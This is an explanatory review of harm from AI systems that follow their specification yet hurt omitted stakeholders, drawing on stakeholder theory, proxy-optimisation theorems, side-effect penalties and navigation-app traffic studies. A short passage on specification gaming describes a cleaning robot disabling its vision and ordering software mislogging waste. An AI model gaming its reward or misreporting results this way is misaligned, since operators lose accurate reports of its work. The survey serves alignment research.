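# Harm from AI systems that followed their instructions correctly but left someone out

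## What counts as harm from correct compliance

An AI system can do exactly what its owner asked and still harm someone the owner never thought about, even though nothing malfunctions and nobody intends harm. Researchers have looked for this kind of harm in recommender systems, hiring software, customer-service systems and, more recently, AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

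Harm from correct compliance can be quite ordinary, as in this invented case. A grocer buys software to order stock. The software must keep the shelves full at the lowest cost, stay within a weekly budget, buy only from approved suppliers and keep to the shop's standard terms, which allow changes to an order until six o'clock on the evening before delivery. Because later forecasts are more accurate, the software places large provisional orders and cuts them at ten to six. One supplier, a small dairy, needs two days to make its yoghurt, which it packs in jars with the shop's label. One week the software orders 400 jars, then cuts the order to 250 when all 400 are already in the dairy's cold store. Nobody else will buy the other 150. The software has broken no rule, and the shop has full shelves and less waste.

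The grocer is the *operator*, the person or organisation that deploys a system and sets its specification. The *specification* is everything the operator tells the system to achieve or avoid: objectives, rules, prompts, settings and the measures the operator uses to judge the results. The shop assistant who checks the orders on a screen each morning is the *user*, the person who deals with the system directly. In a one-person business, the operator and user may be the same. A *principal* is anyone whose instructions the system should act on, here the grocer and, within limits, the assistant. The dairy is a *third party* because the system affects it but it neither deploys nor uses the system. It is also a *stakeholder*, the broader term for anyone whose interests the system can affect, and an *omitted stakeholder* because its interests appear nowhere in the specification.

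Four questions separate this harm from its neighbours.

1. Compliance: did the system do what the specification asked, on a fair reading?
2. Absence: was the harmed person absent from the objective, the constraints and the measures of success?
3. Design: would considering that person have changed the design?
4. Baseline: compared with what is the person worse off?

A case counts as harm from correct compliance if the answers to the questions about compliance, absence and design are all yes, and the person was worse off against a stated baseline. The dairy example meets this test, but it is invented, so its details could be chosen to fit. Real cases are harder to judge because records rarely show what an operator had in mind, and each question is difficult in its own way.

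### Two readings of compliance

On the wide reading, every instruction includes an unstated requirement not to wrong anyone. The ordering software then did not comply, and harm from correct compliance can hardly exist. On the narrow reading, an instruction covers what the operator wanted from it, including much that the operator left unsaid, but not what the operator owes to strangers.

Ordinary speech supports the wide reading. Someone who sends a neighbour out for milk and gets stolen milk will deny having asked for that. The wide reading also has a history in AI research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a class of accident called "negative side effects". In its example, a robot must carry a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because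 an objective that omits the vase implicitly treats what happens to it as unimportant. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything. The paper argued that the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for learning agents, also assumes that people who set a goal usually want it met within safety limits they have not spelled out.

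OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a similar principle. Models must interpret instructions in light of the plausible goals and preferences of developers, users, third parties and OpenAI itself. If third parties' preferences help determine what an instruction means, then a system that disregards those preferences has misread the instruction.

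The case for the narrow reading starts with the milk example. The sender does not want stolen milk, whether from dislike of theft or fear of the police, and the narrow reading respects either wish because it is the sender's own. The harder case is a sender who never considered the matter and is happy with the result, like our grocer, who is pleased with the month's figures. Saying that the software misread the grocer credits the grocer with a concern for the dairy that the grocer did not have. It also shifts the blame from the operator to the software, because every thoughtless instruction is then treated as a good instruction badly followed.

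Developers also need the narrow reading for some of their own distinctions. OpenAI separates three broad risks: the model pursues the wrong goal, makes a mistake in carrying out the right one, or causes harm simply by following instructions. The wide reading would leave the last category nearly empty. OpenAI's examples for that category are self-harm instructions and help with violence, where the harm is obvious, so they don't show that the company was considering strangers who get overlooked. OpenAI also forbids its models to adopt enforcing morality as a goal of their own.

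*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values the developer Anthropic intends for its Claude models, distinguishes more sharply between principals, whose instructions the model should give weight to, and third parties, whose interests it should give weight to. It compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not break the safety codes that protect other people. A contractor who refuses to leave out a fire door has understood the client's request and declined it. Concern for others limits compliance in this case without changing what the request means, so the comparison does not support the wide reading.

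The narrow reading is more convincing, so from here on "correct compliance" means doing what the operator specified, interpreted in light of the operator's own purposes, without error and without exploiting a loophole. A system can comply correctly in this sense and still behave badly.

The definition needs care with AI agents because they often work under two sets of instructions. OpenAI tells its models to favour methods that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. An agent that disrupts a stranger while running a customer's errand may therefore do everything the customer asked and still break its developer's rule. Under the definition, compliance depends on the operator's instructions.

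Errands also leave the agent to choose the means. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an agent has to fill in missing details itself while controlling its side effects in the world. When the agent chooses the means, it has complied if the operator, considering only their own purposes, would accept what it did. How much blame it deserves is a separate question. Askell and colleagues hold a model to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what it is told to do, much as a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked is more culpable than one who does so on the client's orders.

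### Malfunction, gaming, misuse and trade-offs

Small changes to the dairy example would turn it into each of the related kinds of harm. If the software had confused jars with crates and ordered twelve times too many, that would be a malfunction, because it would not have followed its instructions correctly. OpenAI's example of a misunderstood task, in which a user asks a model to clean up a computer desktop and it deletes all the files, belongs in the same category. So does the case of the Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a passenger about a refund, since the airline didn't want it to give that answer.

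Specification gaming also fails on compliance, though for another reason. Suppose the grocer measures waste from a stock log, and the software logs stale yoghurt as staff lunches. The wording of the target is satisfied and its author would reject the result. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot, rewarded for an environment free of messes, that disables its own vision so that it finds none. They file such "reward hacking" next to negative side effects, as two ways of writing down the wrong objective, and the two are easy to confuse. A rough test is to show the operator everything that happened. An operator whose specification the system has gamed will feel cheated. The grocer in the original story got what the grocer wanted, and somebody else paid. (The test is only rough because the vase may well belong to the robot's owner. "Negative side effects" takes in damage to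 the operator's own interests, so it covers more than harm to omitted people.)

Misuse is a simpler case. If the grocer sets up the late cancellations to ruin the dairy and buy its premises, the grocer is targeting the dairy rather than leaving it out.

A deliberate trade-off is hard to tell apart from an omission. Suppose the grocer had calculated beforehand that late changes would cost the dairy sixty pounds a week and save the shop two hundred, and had gone ahead. The software and the unsold jars would be the same, and the dairy would still appear in no objective, constraint or measure. The case would differ only on the question of design, because somebody had considered the dairy and left the design as it was. The dairy may have a stronger complaint than before, but the complaint would now be about how the grocer weighed the two sums. An investigator cannot tell from the system's logs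 whether the operator overlooked someone or made a trade-off that left no trace in the specification. Emails, minutes, design notes or testimony might show which happened. Without them, a claim that the operator never thought of someone is an inference.

A callous grocer would have changed nothing even after thinking about the dairy, and it would be odd if callousness stopped the harm from counting. The design question therefore has to assume an operator who gives the person's interest some ordinary weight. A cheap remedy is good evidence that the answer is yes, and so is a prompt redesign after a complaint. The shop, for example, could fix its order for made-to-order goods two days ahead and accept a little more waste. The answer is no for the rival grocer across the road, who loses customers to the fuller shelves. Nobody considered that rival either, but keeping shelves full is a fair way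 to compete, and considering the rival would have changed nothing.

### Who can be left out

Research on side effects began with states of the environment, such as the condition of vases and walls. Amodei and colleagues recognized these as a stand-in for the real concern, negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision. They wrote that a side effect everybody likes doesn't need to be avoided. Value sensitive design, a different tradition, had started with people. This method, associated above all with Batya Friedman of the University of Washington, takes account of human values throughout the design of a technology.

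*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines direct stakeholders as the people or organisations who interact with a computer system or its output, and indirect stakeholders as everyone else affected by its use. Designers often ignore indirect stakeholders. For instance, designers of computerised medical records often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little attention to patients' privacy.

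In one project, researchers put a large screen in an office and fed it live video of a public plaza, to find out whether a digital window would benefit the occupants. Early on, they noticed that people crossing the plaza were appearing on the screen without knowing it. They surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed another 30. In the survey, more women than men expressed concern about the invasion of privacy. Considering the passers-by changed what the team studied and gave later designers a reason to build such displays differently, which partly answers the design question.

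The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders differs from the one between users and third parties. The dairy reads the orders that the software outputs, so it is arguably a direct stakeholder under Friedman's definition. A designer can miss people in either class. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) gives a worked example of a medical service with doctor ratings. The direct stakeholders it lists include elderly people who would benefit from the service but have no internet access, and the indirect stakeholders include young doctors without the reputation to earn a good rating.

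However, indirect stakeholders are usually harder to find. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (2026) says that designers of these services risk missing whole groups if they do not know the local conditions. The search also has no natural end. Friedman and colleagues concede that for some designs every human being is an indirect stakeholder of some sort, and they suggest giving priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. Under that rule, a small group with moderate losses gets no priority.

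Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, think the concept of a stakeholder is too loose. They trace it to R. Edward Freeman's 1984 work on corporate strategy, and they test the version used in value sensitive design on an imagined program that predicts for judges whether a defendant will reoffend. The owner of a for-profit prison gains if the program predicts too much reoffending. Because the program affects the owner, the owner counts as a stakeholder whose perspective designers ought to value, which Ajmani and colleagues find absurd. They add that researchers choose the "key" stakeholders at their own discretion.

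The argument depends on its premise that every stakeholder's perspective deserves to be valued. In their practical advice, Friedman and colleagues ask for less: designers should list the benefits and harms for each group and then look for conflicts. But the prison owner example shows that the absence question can establish that someone was left out of a specification without settling whether they have a just complaint. If an accurate program empties some cells, the owner is an omitted stakeholder and is worse off, but few people would say that anyone had wronged the owner.

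The person giving instructions can also consider a group but overlook some of its members. An employer who screens job applications by software may have thought hard about applicants, with prompt replies, a readable form and a check that men and women pass at equal rates. If the software marks down gaps in employment, people who spent years caring for a parent are at a disadvantage, and none of the employer's measures shows it. The dairy was overlooked in the same way. The shop's standard terms give suppliers a deadline, so somebody once thought about suppliers, presumably wholesalers with goods already in a warehouse. Users can be overlooked this way too. Askell and colleagues discuss an operator who tells a model to reply only in formal English, perhaps without imagining that a customer might write in French.

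A subgroup matters only if its members are harmed because of the trait that sets them apart, such as the career gap or the two days of yoghurt-making. This condition is needed because every person belongs to some subgroup that no designer considered, if subgroups are defined narrowly enough.

A case of omission can also change category once the operator learns of the harm. Suppose the dairy writes to the grocer in March and sets out its losses. If the grocer weighs those losses and carries on, the case becomes a trade-off. If the grocer files the letter without weighing them, it becomes disregard, meaning that the operator knows about the person and has not weighed their interests. The software can stay the same throughout, so the dates of complaints matter as much as the state of the code. Some warnings never reach the operator. Operators often do not follow a model's conversations as they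 happen, as Askell and colleagues note, and some run automated pipelines with no human user, so nobody may read a supplier's reply to an automated order. An operator who set up the reply address and reads none of the replies has at best a weak claim to ignorance, whatever a court would say the operator should have foreseen.

### Worse off than what?

Researchers ran into the baseline problem when they tried to penalize AI systems for side effects. The simplest penalty measures the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the environment's present state, s_i, and its starting state, s_0. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent under this penalty would resist every change, including natural changes and those that people make. A better penalty compares the state that follows from the agent's actions with the state that would have followed had it done nothing. But it isn't always clear what counts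 as doing nothing. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box, for example, is not being passive. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a known safe way of doing the task might serve as the baseline instead.

By 2017, most approaches measured side effects against a baseline in which the agent does nothing, according to *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In the paper's own test, an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, but it can also push a box. A separate performance score deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a continuous wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. The agent cannot retrieve the box from either position. The designers could write that score because they had decided beforehand what counted as damage, which nobody does for the dairy.

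Whether the dairy was harmed, and by how much, depends on the alternative used for comparison. Suppose the dairy makes 50 pence on each jar it sells and loses 40 pence on each jar it cannot sell. In the week of the cut order, it earns £125 on 250 jars and loses £60 on the other 150, which leaves £65. Before the software, the grocer telephoned a firm order for 200 jars, worth £100 to the dairy, so the dairy is £35 worse off than under the old arrangement. It is £65 better off than if it had no dealings with the shop, and £60 worse off than under a design that fixed the order at 250 jars two days ahead.

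All three figures are correct. The last comparison fits the design question best because it isolates the effect of the omission, but it is the hardest to observe because nobody ran that design. Studies of real systems more often compare conditions before and after a system was introduced, or people it affected with people it did not. A grocer who says the dairy is lucky to have the business is using the middle comparison and does not address the sixty pounds.

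Someone who was left out can also have a complaint even if they are no worse off by any baseline. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), who write on ethical risk in AI, separate harms from wrongs. In their example, a reckless driver who hits nothing may have wronged people without harming them. They also distinguish those who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those who are exposed to it, though one person can be all three. The grocer decides and benefits, while the dairy bears most of the risk. If the early forecast holds one week and the shop takes all 400 jars, the dairy loses nothing, but it has still run a risk it had no say in.

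## Why optimisation tends to harm people the specification omits

Optimisation tends to harm people the specification omits because they often have something that can be used to meet the objective. The grocer, for example, keeps the freedom to change an order at ten to six by making it harder for the dairy to plan its week. Leaving the dairy out of the objective would not explain this harm by itself, because software that ignored its effects on the dairy might help it about as often as it hurt it.

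Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of this kind of competition and proved where it leads.

### Attributes that share a budget

In the model, a list of L numbers, s = (s_1, ..., s_L), describes the state of the world. Each number is an *attribute*, some aspect of the world that a human values. The human's utility, U(s), is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is better. The world can only reach states where C(s) ≤ 0, and C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. When C(s) = 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute i also has a floor, b_i, below which it cannot fall.

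The human acts through a robot and gives it a *proxy objective*, a measurable target that stands in for what the human values. The proxy includes only J of the L attributes, with J < L, and is continuous and strictly increasing in those J. The robot changes the world gradually, stays within the constraint, and maximises the proxy in the long run.

If this process settles at some state e, then each attribute k that the proxy omits ends at its floor, e_k = b_k (Theorem 1).

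To prove this, suppose the state settles at e while some omitted attribute k is still above its floor. Lowering k by a small amount ε frees part of the budget, because C is strictly increasing. Because C is also continuous, the robot can use that part to raise a mentioned attribute j by some δ > 0. The proxy ignores k and rises with j, so the new state scores higher than e. A robot that optimises fully would therefore not have settled at e.

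The proof doesn't use the human's utility U, so the theorem holds whether the omitted attribute matters to the human, to a stranger or to nobody. That is why it is relevant to omitted stakeholders. But reading an attribute as another person's interest is an interpretation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a single human and leave combining several people's preferences to future work. In their example of a content recommender, the attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and all four count because the designer cares about them. A designer who forgets one of these may eventually feel the loss, but the grocer never will.

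### Twelve units and three interests

Suppose twelve units of a shared resource are divided among speed for users (x), revenue for the operator (y) and quiet for the neighbours (z), as might happen when a route-finding app sends drivers down residential streets. None of the three can be negative. The true value is √x + √y + √z, so each extra unit of any one adds less than the one before. The proxy, √x + √y, leaves out quiet. Optimisation starts from (3, 3, 6) and raises speed and revenue equally.

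| State (x, y, z) | Proxy, √x + √y | Neighbours' part, √z | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 6) | 3.46 | 2.45 | 5.91 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 | 0.00 | 4.90 |

The proxy rises throughout, so an operator who checked only the proxy would see continuous success. True value rises at first, peaks at (4, 4, 4) and then falls, passing its starting level when the neighbours have about 2.2 of their original 6 units. An operator who checked true value at that point would conclude that nothing had changed.

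Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain early gains of this kind with a quantity they call *sensitivity*, (∂U/∂s_i)/(∂C/∂s_i), which measures how much value a little more of the resource adds when given to attribute i. In this example it equals 1/(2√s_i). At the start it is 0.29 for speed and for revenue but only 0.20 for quiet, so moving a little of the resource away from the neighbours adds more value than it removes. At (4, 4, 4) all three sensitivities are 0.25, and every further transfer removes more value than it adds.

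The neighbours get none of the early gain. Moving from (3, 3, 6) to (4, 4, 4) would be a sensible change of priorities if all three interests belonged to one person, but here they belong to different people. The neighbours are worse off than at the start as soon as they lose the first unit, long before any problem appears in the total.

### When the omitted interest survives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call Theorem 1 unsurprising and add that the end state "may not even be suboptimal". If a noise law guarantees the neighbours three units of quiet, optimisation ends at (4.5, 4.5, 3). The total value is then 5.97, higher than at the start, even though the neighbours have lost half their quiet.

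A second theorem gives conditions under which total utility must fall. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact for every u.) The floor of an omitted attribute must also be low enough. Full optimisation then drives utility below any chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy mentions. In the worked example the floor is zero, so utility falls only to 4.90.

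Theorem 1 does not hold when the interests do not share a resource. If speed and revenue shared six units, and another six could be used only for the neighbours' quiet, reducing quiet would free no units for the proxy.

It can also fail when the omitted interest moves with a mentioned one. Suppose smoother driving is both faster and quieter, so that z always equals x. Starting from (4, 4, 4), optimisation now ends at (2, 8, 2), because a unit of speed uses two units of the resource and a unit of revenue uses only one. The neighbours keep something, but they are protected only as much as the users are.

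Finally, optimisation may stop early because the system is weak, time runs out or somebody decides to stop it. The best stopping point in the original example is (4, 4, 4), but the proxy does not show this, since its value there is 4.00 and still rising. The theorem is therefore better evidence of the direction a system pushes in than of how far any real system goes.

### Externalities and incomplete contracts

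Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, begin with the first theorem of welfare economics. If markets are perfectly competitive and people can trade everything, including effects on third parties, then voluntary trade leads to a Pareto-efficient result, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Economists call an effect on third parties an externality when there is no market for it. For example, nobody can buy or sell the neighbours' quiet, so the operator can disturb it without paying.

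This explains why the operator ignores the neighbours. Theorem 1 shows what a thorough optimiser then does. If the system were weak, the neighbours might keep most of their quiet even with a careless operator.

Requiring efficiency also does little to protect the neighbours. Every division of all twelve units is Pareto efficient, including (6, 6, 0), because nobody can give the neighbours a unit without taking it from someone else. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that market outcomes give little weight to people who start with little. Somebody must also decide who holds which rights before any trading starts. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the operator has to buy it from them, but if the operator has a right to make noise, the neighbours have to pay for quiet.

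The incomplete-contract account suits the dairy better, since the dairy and the shop already trade on agreed terms. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every circumstance, but real contracts almost never do. The parties fail to foresee something, or find that working it out and writing it down takes too much effort. Courts cannot verify some matters, and the parties leave others to later negotiation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers leave objectives incomplete for similar reasons, and that these gaps are routine and largely unavoidable.

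Leaving something out of a specification is an oversight only if the designer failed to foresee that it would matter. A designer who left out the neighbours' quiet because it was expensive to measure had thought of them, so that choice is closer to a trade-off.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply a result from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom to interests that are hard to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests miss, so a flat salary may work better. Similarly, a designer who can easily reward a self-driving car for speed, but not for accommodating other drivers, may do better to reward speed less. The designer can do this without a good measure of the other drivers' interests, but has to have thought of those interests first.

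Human workers have another safeguard in the implied terms of a job. Someone paid per box to carry boxes will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, because they expect that breaking it would mean paying for it, losing work or feeling ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can read and predict a community's norms in this way. They oppose building in a fixed list of values because the right action depends on the situation. For example, nobody minds a broken vase if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment.

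A system that learns a community's norms could protect many people its designers never listed, but only those whose mistreatment the community would punish. If grocers routinely cancel orders late and nobody in the trade objects, a system that has learned the trade's norms will cancel late too.

### Writing a fuller objective, or revising it

The obvious remedy is to add whatever is missing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, examined how much a designer would have to write to get this right in advance. They consider an objective that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment and that scores only outcomes. The agent then maximises it with full knowledge of the environment. For the result to stay above a safety threshold, the objective must contain at least

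(1/p) × D

bits of information about what the designer really wants. D is a measure of divergence that grows as the value of optimising an arbitrary objective approaches zero. Roughly, it reflects the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. To find p, take each outcome in turn, ask how likely a capable agent is to achieve it, averaged over possible environments, and keep the highest answer. If p is small, any particular safe outcome may prove unattainable, so the designer has to supply many alternatives. In the example of an agent that maintains a company's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

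The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Real preferences have far more structure. For example, the single instruction "Do not cancel goods the supplier has already made" covers countless outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes that share a value and argue that the requirement can remain enormous, but they leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work. They also note that a system deployed with frozen parameters is not explicitly optimising an objective of this kind, so the result applies only loosely to today's language-model agents.

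It does weaken the hope that a long enough list of stakeholders would make a very capable optimiser safe. Because the bits describe the designer's own preferences, even a perfect objective would not protect a stranger the designer doesn't care about. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they know about it. But designers who have omitted a stakeholder may learn of the failure only when somebody gets hurt.

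The same work includes a more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law". Under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information can improve on an untrained system if the designer limits how hard the agent optimises. The result proves that a useful limit exists, like the safe stopping point in the twelve-unit example, but does not locate it. Marklund and colleagues also suggest continually updating the objective, but leave open when that would avert catastrophe.

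Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add updating to their model by letting the human inspect the state at regular intervals and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because between two inspections the robot could destroy a vast amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. The only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, taking from omitted attributes only what it can use. If the human then picks the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, any change near the current state that raises the proxy also raises true value. The human can repeat this step as long as the robot moves slowly compared with the inspections. In the worked example, speed and revenue are the right attributes to mention until the state reaches (4, 4, 4), where the human should stop.

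But this human sees the whole state, including everything the proxy omits, and knows how much each attribute matters. Revising the proxy will help the neighbours only if somebody measures the noise and decides that it counts. An operator who reviews speed and revenue may revise the proxy every week without ever taking the neighbours into account.

### Penalising side effects

If nobody can list everything that matters, a designer can discourage change in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an extreme version, in which the robot must hold every omitted attribute constant. With a suitable proxy, any increase in the proxy is then a real improvement. In the worked example the robot would do nothing, because speed and revenue already share their six units equally. The neighbours would keep all their quiet, and the total would stay at 5.91 instead of reaching 6.00.

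Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, put a price on change instead of forbidding it. At each step the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the new state departs from a baseline state s', and β sets the size of the penalty. Their preferred measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all possible states:

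d(s_t; s'_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s'_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

Here S is the set of all states, and R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it receives a larger penalty. A cruder measure that checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline gives both the same penalty.

The choice of baseline also matters. In one small simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, it left the sushi alone. But with that baseline, an agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the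 vase was broken in the baseline too. A stepwise baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, avoided both problems.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of extra goals and penalised changes in its ability to pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could do on extra goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The extra goals can be random, and as few as five were enough in some tests. The full version of the method avoided the side effect in all five test worlds, including one where a standard learning agent walked into a pacing human. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method to much larger simulated worlds, using a single random extra goal.

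The designers did not have to tell the agent that bumping into people was bad, which is an advantage. But both penalties measure what the agent itself can still do. In the test world, contact removes the human from the grid and so changes the state that the agent's goals depend on, but noise that keeps a neighbour awake may change nothing the system represents. The penalties would also do little to protect the dairy. Cutting this week's order leaves the software just as able to order yoghurt next week, so the penalty would stay close to zero until the dairy went out of business.

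Someone still has to decide what the system represents and how much each part matters. Krakovna and colleagues weight all states equally by default and suggest learning better weights from human feedback. Those weights would depend on whose feedback the designers collected.

### Giving weight to what others can achieve

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, turned from the agent's own future abilities to other people's. When their agent finishes its task and leaves the world in state s', its reward becomes

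α_1 · r_1 + γ · Σ_i α_i · E[V_i(s')].

Here r_1 is the acting agent's ordinary reward, V_i(s') is how well another agent i can do from the state left behind, E averages over what i might want, and γ discounts the future. The numbers α are "caring coefficients", and when α_i is zero, the acting agent ignores i.

In one experiment, two agents acted at the same time and both needed the only key to a factory. The first agent's weight on its own reward, α_1, was fixed at 1. With almost no weight on the second agent, the first left with the key, and the two scored −24 and −123. Once the weight on the second agent passed about one ninetieth, the first agent returned the key and the scores became −25 and −33, so the first lost one point and the second gained ninety. When that weight was above 1, the first agent let the second go first, which reversed the scores to −33 and −25 and left the total unchanged.

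A small weight achieves much less in the twelve-unit example. If the objective includes α√z, the neighbours end up with 12α²/(2 + α²) units, which is 4 when α is 1, 1.33 when it is 0.5 and only 0.06 when it is 0.1. A small weight works when there is an easy remedy, like returning a key or giving a dairy two days' notice, but it does little when everyone wants the same units.

Giving one party too much weight can hurt another. In a second simulated world, the shortest path to an exit crosses the garden of another agent, who is very upset when anyone walks through it. The acting agent crosses the garden if it gives the owner no weight, and goes round if the weight is 1. If the weight is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

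How the designer combines people's interests also matters. In another test, the acting agent must leave a doll somewhere for the others to use next. If its reward depends on the others' average prospects, it leaves the doll near most of them. If the reward depends on the worst case, it minimises the distance to whoever is furthest away. If the reward counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would leave one agent worse off.

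*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) later presented this approach as a way to respect diverse human values. In the earlier work, Alamdari and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed how to get a realistic picture of what others want, and that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. Their agent can work from a probability distribution over the interests others might have, so it does not need a list of names. But somebody must supply that distribution and set the coefficients. A person whose interests are missing from the distribution has, in effect, a coefficient of zero, as the dairy did in the grocer's original specification.

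## Experiments and case records from recommender systems

A recommender chooses what to show someone by predicting how that person will respond. It gathers candidates, such as posts, restaurants or routes, scores each one and puts the highest first. In a social feed, the score usually combines the predicted chances of a click, a reply or a share, each multiplied by a weight that the platform sets. A navigation app scores routes mainly by predicted travel time. Both scores are based on predictions about the person using the app.

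Many of the people affected are not looking at the screen. A post may attack someone who has never opened the app. Writers, musicians and shops depend on their place in a list that the platform arranges for its customers. Suppose a food app predicts that 10% of the people who notice one café will order from it, and 9.9% for the café next door. If a thousand customers notice the first café in the list and only half of them read on to the second, the first gets 100 orders and the second about 50. The customers lose almost nothing by this, but a tiny difference in the prediction has given one café twice the trade of the other. (The figures are invented, and a platform that needs its suppliers has some reason to count them.)

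Route recommendation is the easiest case to study because cars are easy to count and houses have fixed locations. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) uses a navigation app as a teaching case for computer science students. The students start from a standard shortest-path algorithm, adapt it to changing traffic, and then look for groups whose interests conflict with those of the app's users. These groups include local residents, parents, lorry drivers and local authorities.

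### Congestion and the people beside the road

A navigation app can delay other drivers and expose residents to more noise, air pollution and danger. Reducing the delays may make conditions worse for residents.

Suppose 100 drivers have to cross a town. The main road takes 10 minutes plus 0.1 minutes for every car on it, and a residential street always takes 18 minutes. If each driver picks the faster route, 80 take the main road and 20 take the street, since both routes then take 18 minutes. The drivers spend 1,800 minutes in total. A planner who wanted to minimise that total would send only 40 cars down the main road, where the trip would take 14 minutes, and 60 down the street. The total would fall to 1,640 minutes, but traffic past the houses would triple. If each car on the street harmed the residents as much as 8 minutes of delay harms a driver, the best division, counting that harm,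 would be 80 and 20 again.

Most of the mathematical work is about the drivers. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, modelled two routes between the same two places. The share of traffic heading for route l is

R_l = (1 − α) · r_l⁰ + α · r_l(τ),

where α is the fraction of drivers who use an app, r_l⁰ is the fixed habit of everyone else, and r_l(τ) is the share of app users who choose the route given the current travel times τ. Each road admits a limited number of cars, and fewer once it is congested. Toso and colleagues proved that traffic in this model always settles into a single stable pattern. When many drivers use the app and follow it closely, that pattern can include longer average journeys. It can also include a queue at the entrance that keeps growing, even though the two roads together have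 room for everybody. Drivers without the app wait in that queue too, which makes them third parties, but the model contains no residents.

### Three Italian cities

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated morning rush-hour traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They estimated trips from the GPS records of private vehicles and requested routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. They raised the share of drivers following a service's routes from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, and ran each step ten times with different randomly chosen drivers. The other drivers took fairly fast routes with random deviations, to imitate imperfect knowledge of the city.

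In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions per vehicle fell in all three cities when a few drivers used the apps, but levelled off or rose again for most services as more drivers did. The number of road segments in use grew very slightly at low adoption and shrank once adoption passed a threshold between about 25% and 50%.

| City | Fall in road segments used, 0% to 100% adoption | Share of emissions on major roads, 0% to 100% adoption | Adoption level with the lowest emissions |
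|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 18% to 36% | 70–80% |
| Milan | 4–7% | 10% to 26% | 60–100%, depending on the service |
| Rome | 10–14% | 26% to 34% | 20–70%, depending on the service |

In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19% to 22% at full adoption. Results were worst in Rome, where the average saving was only 3.3% even at the best adoption level for each service. Above certain adoption levels there, four services produced more emissions than no navigation, by up to 9.1% for Bing Maps. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the apps sent Rome's drivers onto major roads that were already busy, while Florence had an underused arterial road that could take the extra traffic. The effect of TomTom's eco-routing changed with adoption in much the same way as that of the other services, so choosing greener routes did not lower the city's emissions once enough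 drivers did it.

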